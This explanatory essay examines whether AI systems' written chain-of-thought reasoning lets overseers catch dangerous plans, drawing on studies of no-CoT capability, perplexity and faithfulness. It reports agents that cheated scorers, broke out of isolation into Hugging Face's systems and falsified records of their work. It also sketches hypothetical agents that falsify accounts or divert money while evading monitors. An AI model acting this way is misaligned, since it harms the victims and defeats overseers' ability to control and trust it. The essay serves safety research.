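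When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models were highly accurate. He ran too few trials for a reliable estimate, and the models may have memorized a program, since textbooks often include one for the Tower of Hanoi. But even a memorized program shows that a model can state the general solution. To write out the moves, it has to apply that solution hundreds of times and keep track of every disk, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Lawsen estimates that ten disks take roughly 10,000 tokens, and a model that gets 99.99% of its tokens right would write that many without an error only about 37% of the time.

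The models also made the task harder. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles they usually listed the moves without writing the position after each one, a habit that Hu and Shu blamed for failed plans in Blocksworld. So the Hanoi failures show that a model's text can contain the right method but omit the states the model needs to carry it out, not that written reasoning can't support a long plan.

All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't establish limits for current models. The *World Agent* results are better evidence about models of late 2026. They suggest that long runs still go wrong, though more gradually than in the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues reported.

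### A detour test with and without text

None of these studies separates what a model's text contributes from what its weights already contain. The detour test that Vafa and colleagues used on their taxi networks could do so if researchers ran it on reasoning models. They would fine-tune a model on many routes through an invented city, so that its knowledge of the streets had to come from its weights rather than a map in the prompt. The model would then give directions one turn at a time, while a program sometimes forced a detour.

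The researchers would run every journey under three conditions. The model would give each turn immediately, reason in writing before each turn, or produce the same amount of filler before each turn. The filler condition would show how much of any improvement came from the extra computation. If the model handled detours well without writing, it would already have a usable internal map. If it failed on detours without writing but succeeded with it, and filler didn't help, the improvement would come from the content of the written reasoning.

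To test whether the text described one city, the researchers would collect every statement about a street from thousands of separate traces and try to draw a single map from them. If the statements fitted together, written reasoning would be a real substitute for a coherent world model, at least in that city. If the map required some streets to be both open and closed, the text would be consistent only within each journey, even if the model reached its destinations.

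## The safety argument from readable plans

Overseers could make use of written reasoning even if it never described one consistent world. They need it only to reveal a dangerous plan before the model carries the plan out. The argument that it will do so applies the five premises from the start to dangerous plans:

1. A model's internal knowledge is fragmented.
2. Writing out its reasoning lets the model join the fragments.
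3. Dangerous plans require this joining.
4. The text shows the plan.
5. These conditions will last.

If all five are true, anyone who watches the text is watching the danger.

The first two premises don't establish the third because, as earlier examples showed, models also combine some facts without writing out their reasoning, or during training. So the third premise has to be that dangerous plans require written reasoning.

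The safety argument also has support that doesn't depend on models having fragmented knowledge. A courier who knows every street in a city may still need paper to find the shortest route through forty addresses, because the calculation is too long to do mentally. A transformer's fixed number of layers similarly limits how long a calculation it can do without writing. If models write out their reasoning because of this limit, the safety argument could hold even if they acquired perfectly coherent internal world models. It would fail if developers gave models enough capacity to do long calculations without writing them out.

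### How the argument developed

In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which a language model writes out its reasoning and an overseer checks it. The overseer could reject an answer because of how the model had reached it, for example by working out how to deceive someone, even if the answer looked fine. Researchers would need tests of whether the written reasoning was authentic, models that passed those tests, and tools for overseeing what the models wrote.

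She suggested building models with fewer layers, so that they could do less in a single pass and would depend more on their text. She recognized that this might make them less capable, and that a safe model had to be reasonably competitive to be a real alternative. She also warned that training a model to write only approved reasoning could teach it to hide the rest.

*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* later expressed a similar idea as three predictions about the first artificial general intelligences, or AIs about as capable as people across most intellectual work. They would have language models at their core, solve complex tasks by writing English, and be unable to form an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass. The essay gave these predictions a probability of only about 20%, assuming that such AIs arrive before 2030. One reason for doubt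 was that reinforcement learning might lead AIs to develop their own language, which would be more powerful than English and which people could not understand.

By 2025, when Korbak and colleagues published their position paper, the strongest models reasoned at length in text. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, called this luck. He said that ten years earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where nobody could have read their goals or plans. Lanham, like Korbak and colleagues, asks whether a model's computation passes through the text it writes. The position paper bases its answer on the limits of the transformer. Neither argument relies on the claim that a model's knowledge is fragmented.

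### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a monitor to find some of a model's reasoning in its written chain of thought. Models can't complete some tasks without writing out their reasoning, and they tend to write it out even on tasks they could complete without it.

Suppose an agent (a model that acts through software tools) manages a company's accounts and follows an instruction on a web page to transfer money to a stranger. One transfer takes little reasoning, so the agent could have made it without writing anything down. But models often write down what they are doing and why, even when they don't need to. The position paper mentions one that wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to, and others that wrote that they were about to hack or sabotage something. A monitor that caught the transfer by reading such text would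 be relying on this propensity.

An agent that wants to divert money for a year without the auditors noticing has to invent entries that agree with the invoices, the bank statements and one another, and every new entry limits what the next can be. That may well be too much to work out in a forward pass. If so, the agent has to write out its reasoning, and a monitor can read it.

These grounds fail for different reasons. A model might drop the habit of writing out its reasoning if it learned that someone was monitoring it, or if training penalized long reasoning. It can't drop steps it needs for the task, though it might learn to disguise them. Korbak said in his talk that models often fail to keep information out of their reasoning even when instructed to. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitors' success in catching misbehaviour so far is due to necessity and how much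 to propensity.

The safety case in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* requires developers to show that a model can't cause a given catastrophe without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor would detect any written reasoning that made the catastrophe possible. The roadmap's example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control. The safety case covers this risk if the model can't copy itself without written reasoning and the monitor catches every written attempt to work out how.

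The safety argument requires only that the model be unable to reason its way to a dangerous act without the monitor noticing. The written reasoning can still include irrelevant remarks and leave out the model's thinking about harmless matters. This requirement is weaker than general faithfulness, which helps the argument because models sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with their answers.

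### Dangerous coherence

To falsify a year of accounts, an agent has to keep one aim and one consistent picture of its situation over many steps, which might be called dangerous coherence. That picture can be much narrower than a coherent world model. The agent could contradict itself about the climate of Paris and still keep consistent false books. The picture also need not be entirely true, as long as it is accurate enough about the things the agent has to act on.

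Long deceptive projects need this kind of coherence most, because one inconsistent lie can expose the scheme. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe risks to require difficult reasoning. They single out self-exfiltration and sabotage, which require a model to plan ahead and avoid detection.

A model in the right position may not need a plan to do great damage. For example, an agent with access to a hospital's records could delete them with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect more dangers of this sort as people routinely trust AI with high-stakes tasks.

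A confused model can cause harm without intending to. In the earlier example of the emergency dispatcher, a model that wrongly believes Mill Bridge is open sends an ambulance to a closed road. A monitor checking the plan for bad intentions would find none. Fragmented knowledge doesn't simply make a model safer, because it makes a long deception harder but also makes accidents like this more likely.

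A coherent, readable plan can also cause harm that it never mentions. A model might design a cheap chemical plant without considering what its waste water will do to a river downstream. Its reasoning would contain the whole plan but no mention of the river, so a reader would have to foresee the damage without help from the text. The fourth premise would be true, but the conclusion would not follow.

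The safety argument therefore applies best to long deceptive projects. According to the roadmap, developers need a separate safety case for any route to catastrophe that involves no reasoning a monitor could read.

### A chain of five conditions

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) take an overseer's point of view and set out five conditions for monitoring to work. They propose that developers report at least one indicator for each condition.

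| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The written reasoning exists, and complex reasoning needs it | The model reasons in its activations | Raw reasoning and design details, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | Its wording drifts from ordinary language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual computation | The model justifies an answer it had already settled on | Results of several kinds of faithfulness test |
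| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it |
| Reading it adds to watching actions | The text is too poor to help | How much better a monitor does with the text |

The conditions are ordered, and if an early one fails, the later ones become irrelevant. When several indicators worsen at once, Davies and Bearman look for the earliest failed condition to find where monitoring first failed.

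The first condition could hold whether models need text to join scattered facts or to get through long calculations. The last two conditions are not among the five premises. Even a faithful account of a plan is useless if the monitor doesn't recognize the plan as harmful. And if an agent's actions already reveal the plan, the text adds little. OpenAI said in 2025 that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

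Any of these conditions can weaken over time, which the fifth premise addresses. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. They also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully reported the benefit of reading the text but only partly reported the other four indicators.

Davies and Bearman do not address whether the monitor is running on all the relevant activity, and in July 2026 the monitor at OpenAI did not cover all of it.

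### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit weaknesses in software, but nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. A year earlier, Korbak and colleagues had written that AI systems were unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated cyberattack.

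OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate, and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July.

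Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they tried to learn how it worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face.

The agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but still saw it as a way to solve its task. Others read the message board, called what they saw unethical and refused to take part. OpenAI already had monitors reading such reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal use of its coding agents, but not in these evaluations.

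OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later replay of the recorded activity, in which an expanded system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the company had improved the monitors with hindsight for its investigation. Monitors built before the incident might have done worse, though reasoning this explicit would have been hard to miss.

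In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. A security alert about unusual use of credentials finally led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July. *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, objects to relying on readable reasoning partly because warning signs don't help if nobody acts on them.

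Reading the text afterwards was difficult too. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says that this AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. So a monitor can read an agent's open account of wrongdoing and accept its excuse. People might be harder to persuade, but they can't read this much text. According to the roadmap, human reading will be practical mainly in tests before a model's release.

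The incident is weaker evidence of what would happen if a model wanted to hide its plans from its overseers. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

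OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and evaluation runs in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Business Today reports that in September a model in training reached the live internet, and that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The system also looks for patterns in the model's activations, so the quick response can't be credited to readable text alone.

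### Steady goals and patchy knowledge

One objection to the safety argument is that a model's goals may be more stable than its knowledge. A visitor with a bad map can still reach the station by trying streets until one leads there. If models are like this, fragmented knowledge makes them less efficient at pursuing their goals but doesn't make them safe.

The agents in July behaved much like that visitor. They were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained their answers. Because of this mistake, some kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the correct answer, which did not raise their score. They also did not need a coherent picture of the world to acquire the aim. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to cheat.

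The agents had an aim but still had to plan how to achieve it, and they did much of this planning in text. The message board let them divide the work and build on one another's discoveries, and METR judges that they reached milestones none could have reached alone. In effect, the board combined the knowledge of hundreds of agents, much as a chain of thought combines separate facts for one model. The board also passed on their false belief about the scorer.

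The board also shaped the agents' aims. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group. Their goals were therefore less steady than the objection assumes, and someone reading the text could have seen them change. But agents also kept notes and messages in outside systems, so a monitor has to cover text wherever a model can store it, not just in the chain of thought.

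The objection is stronger against the third premise when every step is easy. Suppose the agent that keeps the accounts has come to slightly prefer one supplier. Whenever an invoice is ambiguous, it decides in that supplier's favour and writes a short, plausible reason. After a year, the supplier has gained a great deal of money. The agent has pursued one aim throughout, but it never had to form a plan or do any difficult reasoning, so it never had to write anything that would reveal the aim to a monitor. Only someone who compared hundreds of these decisions would be likely to notice the pattern.

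### Compared with what?

Written reasoning also makes models more capable, so it may create some of the danger it helps to expose. Whether it makes models safer depends heavily on what it is compared with, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at sabotage. An overseer who sees only its actions stops half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and one who can also read its reasoning stops 90% of them.

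| Model | Would succeed without oversight | Overseer stops | Succeed anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, reasons silently | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Strong, reasons in text | 40 | 90% | 4 |
| Strong, reasons silently | 40 | 50% | 20 |

The model that writes out its reasoning is twice as dangerous as the weak model, but only a fifth as dangerous as a silent model of equal ability. The first comparison would matter more if developers would stop at the weak model, but they have trained their strongest models to reason because people want the extra capability. For anyone who takes that capability as given, the fair comparison is between the two strong models.

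The fifth condition in Davies and Bearman's chain doesn't settle this, because it compares two overseers of the same model, one with access to the reasoning and one without. That comparison measures the benefit of reading the text, but not whatever danger the model gained by learning to write it.

The fair comparison also depends on whether a model that reasons silently can be as capable as one that writes out its reasoning. If it can't, developers who want that capability have to accept the text, and overseers can count on having something to read. If it can, writing is the safer way to get the same capability, but the text is no longer necessary, and developers have a reason to abandon it as soon as silent reasoning is cheaper or faster.

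## How much reasoning models can do without writing

The safety argument requires dangerous plans to be too hard for a model to work out in its activations alone. A mathematical argument shows that some problems are very probably too hard for any ordinary transformer to solve this way. But it gives no way to tell whether working out a particular plan is one of those problems, so researchers have to measure what each model can do without writing.

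### The limit set by a fixed number of layers

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, then swaps pairs of cups 64 times. A model reads the list of swaps and has to say where the ball is without writing out any steps. The obvious method is to follow the ball one swap at a time. Each step depends on the one before, so a 40-layer network that handled one swap per layer could follow the ball through only 40 swaps.

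A transformer can use a faster method because it processes all its input tokens in parallel. With 64 swaps, the first layer can combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups, leaving 32. The second layer combines these into 16, and the sixth produces one rearrangement that gives the final position of every cup. In principle, *L* layers could handle 2ᴸ swaps this way, which is just over a million for 20 layers.

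The fixed number of layers still matters for longer lists. In one pass, a transformer whose numbers have limited precision can solve only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve. Most complexity theorists believe that these circuits can't track five cups through arbitrarily long lists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every such transformer fails in one pass on long enough lists, however well its developers train it.

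Writing removes this limit. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, the next pass needs only that position and the next swap. Even a shallow network can then follow a list as long as the text it can read. A network with 40 layers that writes 64 positions, one token each, has run 2,560 layers in sequence.

These results don't show how long a list a given model can handle in practice. The theory concerns lists that grow without limit, so it implies that a network eventually fails, but not whether it fails after 50 swaps or 50 million. A network may also do far less than its layers allow because it never learned the faster method, just as some of the networks described earlier never learned to combine two facts.

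The steps in a real plan are also harder to count than swaps. Nobody knows how many dependent steps it takes to plan a theft, and a model trained on accounts of hundreds of thefts might have to work out only the few details that are new.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

Researchers can measure no-CoT capability with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes successfully half the time without writing any reasoning. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. To estimate the horizon, researchers collect problems that take people different amounts of time, make the model answer each one immediately, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. Mathematics suits this method well because many problems have short answers that are easy to check.

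A simple curve of this kind is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 10 minutes and *k* is 2. The model then succeeds on 80% of five-minute tasks, 50% of ten-minute tasks and 20% of twenty-minute tasks. It still succeeds on about 1% of tasks that take a person 100 minutes.

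The model can therefore sometimes carry out a plan that lies beyond the horizon. In this example, a model that made a thousand silent attempts at a 100-minute task would succeed about ten times. An overseer who wanted to rule out a catastrophe would care about the success rate on the longest tasks, where there are few successes to measure and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

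Human time is also an imperfect measure of how many steps must happen in sequence. Checking 200 invoices for duplicates might take a person an hour, but a transformer can in principle compare them all in parallel. Following 64 swaps of five cups takes a person a few minutes with pencil and paper, but a model that hasn't learned to combine the swaps may fail completely. A horizon measured on mathematics problems could therefore be much too high or much too low for planning.

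Estimates of how much models can do without writing are rough. A common guess for ordinary transformers is a few minutes of mathematical work. Galetti (2026) writes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needs to produce readable reasoning only at intervals equivalent "by some measures" to about 30 minutes of human calculation. This is weak evidence, because it comes from an opinion column that does not name the measures. If the figure is even roughly right, though, Astra can do a good deal more without writing than join two facts.

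### What changed between GPT-5 and Astra

OpenAI has studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models affect its models' ability to reason silently. Fifteen researchers published the study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on 10 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and finds that they are increasingly able to solve complex tasks without writing out the intermediate steps in detail.

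The researchers used two proxies for monitorability. The first, no-CoT capability, bears on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning. The second, CoT controllability, is a model's ability to alter its written reasoning on instruction while still solving the task. A model with high CoT controllability might still need to write out its reasoning but be able to leave out the incriminating parts.

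Models reasoned better without text when their base model, the network after pretraining, had lower perplexity. Some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The OpenAI researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. OpenAI has a direct interest in this question, since the study calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases.

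The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier study, published in March 2026 by researchers at OpenAI and three universities, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the later study claims only that reinforcement learning *can* raise controllability. The effect may depend on the tasks, the rewards or the starting model. Whatever the reason, developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep a model's reasoning candid.

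A higher score on one of these measures does not mean a model has begun to hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors. No-CoT capability is also only indirect evidence of hiding, because a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. As it reads a text of *n* tokens, the model gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

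log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Pretraining directly lowers this number on the training text. Researchers measure perplexity on text held out of training, so that the model can't do well by memorizing it.

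In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's newest models. He also described a model at about 0.76 that began to solve open problems in mathematics. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the test text came from OpenAI's internal code.

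These differences are larger than they look. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 40% to 47%. Over 20 tokens, the model with the lower score assigns the actual text about 20 times as much probability, because the small advantages on each token multiply.

Lower perplexity should plausibly bring more silent reasoning, because a base model predicts each token in a single forward pass and the text it predicts often leaves out the steps that led to a result. For example, a file might contain a short program followed by the number it printed. To give that number a high probability, the model has to work out what the program does without writing notes first. Pretraining thus rewards a model for doing in its activations what a person would do on paper. But a model can also lower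 its perplexity by learning more facts or a programmer's naming habits, and those gains might not help it plan.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the perplexity of base models is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of the models developers later make from them. The post argues that improvements in perplexity therefore make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. It also calls on all leading developers to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as it says OpenAI has done.

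Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a correlation of this kind would be expected even if neither thing caused the other. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about the sudden success in mathematics that Pachocki described, and it applies to silent reasoning too. A better test would compare base models that differ in perplexity but not in age, size or design, and give them all the same later training.

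The perplexity figures also depend on how developers split text into tokens. A model with longer tokens has more to predict each time, so its score per token tends to be worse. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He adds that the held-out text was limited, as OpenAI acknowledges, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Comparisons between companies are harder still unless both use the same text and tokens, as Microsoft did when it reported 0.819 for one of its base models.

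### Two ways to become more capable

OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. Perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and has since fallen steeply.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave figures that show how far the two kinds of progress can diverge. In his reply to Pachocki, he compared several OpenAI models' pretraining loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Pretraining loss is another name for log-perplexity, so lower is better.

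| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored below o1 and o3. Much of their advantage presumably came from written reasoning, since OpenAI had trained them to produce it. A monitor could benefit from that kind of progress, because the models' added ability came with more text to read.

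If perplexity tracks silent reasoning, OpenAI's models gained little ability to reason silently while their perplexity stayed flat, and have gained a good deal since. They would then have relied on written chain of thought most, relative to what they could do, in about 2025. This inference rests on two sets of numbers that OpenAI and Anthropic published for other purposes, and it could be wrong if reinforcement learning also teaches models to reason silently.

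Kaplan offered his figures as an objection to a proposal by Pachocki. According to The Vanguard USA, Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they reach some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

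This is a convincing criticism of perplexity as a measure of overall danger, but a weaker one if the aim is to preserve monitoring. GPT-4.5 might well have been able to do more in a single forward pass than o3, whose extra ability depended on text that an overseer could read. A developer worried about silent planning might reasonably want to stop progress in single-pass ability sooner than progress in written reasoning. But the table reports no test of silent reasoning, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4.5 was better at it.

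The two companies agree on the main point, since Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without showing it in the chain of thought. He still expects monitoring to help catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escapes from isolated test environments, if developers improve their monitors in step with their models. He also recommends testing directly how well a model can evade a monitor, instead of using perplexity as a proxy.

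### Design and cost

A change in architecture can raise no-CoT capability more abruptly than pretraining can. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before they produce each token of the chain of thought. If a 40-layer network ran through its layers three times before each token, it would do 120 layers of sequential computation per token. There would still be a mathematical limit on how much it could compute without writing, but the limit would be higher.

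A developer can also have a model write down more of its reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a relatively small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a stronger model that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which could mean higher bills and slower replies for a company that answers millions of requests. How much a model has to write is therefore partly a commercial decision.

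### A plan that stops needing text

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's payroll software tries to divert a little money to an outside account. It has to find a calculation to alter, keep the totals in line with the bank statements, make sure the software still passes its tests, and have an innocent reason for the edit. Suppose a skilled programmer would need 12 minutes to work all this out.

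The first version of the agent has a no-CoT time horizon of 4 minutes. Its chance of working out the plan silently is 1 / (1 + 3²), or 10%, using the earlier curve with *k* again equal to 2. A failed attempt might leave totals that don't match. To carry out the plan reliably, the agent would have to reason in text.

The company then replaces the agent with a successor whose horizon is 36 minutes. The plan is the same, but the chance of working it out silently is now 1 / (1 + (1/3)²), or 90%. The plan was well above the first agent's threshold for needing text but is well below the successor's, and nobody had to train the successor to hide anything for this to happen.

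Even the first agent might not need a chain of thought if it could store partial results somewhere else. Suppose the plan splits into four parts that take a programmer 3 minutes each, and the agent can leave the result of each part in the code it is editing. It would complete each part silently 64% of the time and all four about 17% of the time, if success on one part didn't affect the next. This is only modestly better than 10%, and a real plan may not divide this evenly. But an agent's files, messages and past actions all become input to its later steps, so a test that allows only a single immediate answer can underestimate what the agent could plan over a day's work.

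The successor might keep writing chains of thought much like those of the agent it replaced, because a model can continue to write them after it no longer needs to. A developer who read only the chains would see no difference between the two agents. To discover that the successor no longer needed text for a plan of this size, the developer would have to test it on similarly difficult problems without letting it write.

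## Whether the text shows what the model is doing

A model can keep writing chains of thought after it no longer needs them, so an overseer can't assume that the text shows what the model is doing. Researchers study this through faithfulness, monitorability and CoT controllability, which are easy to confuse.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose someone asks a model for 25 times 36. The model retrieves 900 from memory, then writes out a long multiplication that also gives 900. Every line is correct, but the text is unfaithful because the model did not get its answer that way.

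Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from visible evidence, such as the chain of thought. Suppose a programming agent writes that the tests check only two inputs, so it will make the program return the expected results for those two. An observer that reads this can predict that the program will fail on other inputs.

CoT controllability, which OpenAI's November study also measured, is a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues tested it in *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* by asking models to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". A model that solves the problem and leaves out the word has controlled its chain of thought.

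Text can be unfaithful in some details and still reveal a plan. Suppose the programming agent also writes that it looked for a general solution first and gave up, when it actually settled on the shortcut immediately. This account of its reasoning is false, but a monitor reading the text still learns that the program will cheat. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats monitorability as a weaker requirement than complete faithfulness.

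A monitor can also misjudge text that does reflect the computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw. Removing that direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that the step the model wrote about influenced its answer. Three OpenAI models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Their majority verdict matched the human label 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always answering "correct".

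In one case, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters hidden in a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three judges accepted this, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen. Li and colleagues tested whether monitors could spot mistakes, not misconduct. But a monitor that misses a technical error even when given the reference answer might also miss technical sabotage.

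### The hint test

Much of the evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from tests that use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could follow such hints without mentioning them. A 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic extended the test to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the 2025 study found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

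A single switched answer doesn't prove that the hint caused it, because models often give different answers to the same question. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, explain a correction that OpenAI researchers also use. Let p₀ be the share of attempts in which the model gives the hinted answer without the hint, and p₁ the share with it. Of the hinted answers that the model gives with the hint present, the share that must owe something to the hint is at least

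R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model chooses B in 20% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it. Then R, the share of B answers caused by the hint, is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If only 15% of the chains of thought that end in B mention the hint, then at most a quarter of the answers caused by the hint mention it in their chains of thought. The calculation assumes that adding the hint doesn't make the model more likely to reach B in other ways. It also describes only the attempts as a group, so it can't identify which answers the hint caused.

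Young tested whether models that mention a hint in their reasoning also mention it in the answer the user sees. The data came from 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions with six kinds of misleading hints, including a professor's opinion and information the model was not supposed to have. In 10,506 cases the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words associated with the hint.

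| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. That is 63% of the 9,222 cases in which the reasoning mentioned it. In another 11.8%, neither text gave any sign of the hint. The models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the reasoning alone mentioned the hint in only 19.6% of cases.

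The comparison between reasoning and answers is more reliable than the absolute figures. Young searched for words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in reasoning that doesn't acknowledge the hint, and the search missed acknowledgements that used other words. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the search found a sign of the hint in 97.6% of cases. But when Young used a language model to judge the chains of thought in a companion study, the faithfulness rate for these hints was only 53.9%. Some of the 10,506 cases may also be ordinary mistakes, because Young counted a model as influenced whenever it gave the hinted wrong answer.

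### Computation and rationalization

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning. The model can choose the hinted answer in a single forward pass and then write a justification that doesn't affect it. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues argued that this explains the failures in earlier hint tests. They distinguished written reasoning that works as computation from reasoning that works as rationalization. A model is rationalizing if it immediately picks one hotel and then lists its attractions, but it is computing if it works out the total price of six hotels with different taxes and discounts, because each line depends on the ones before it.

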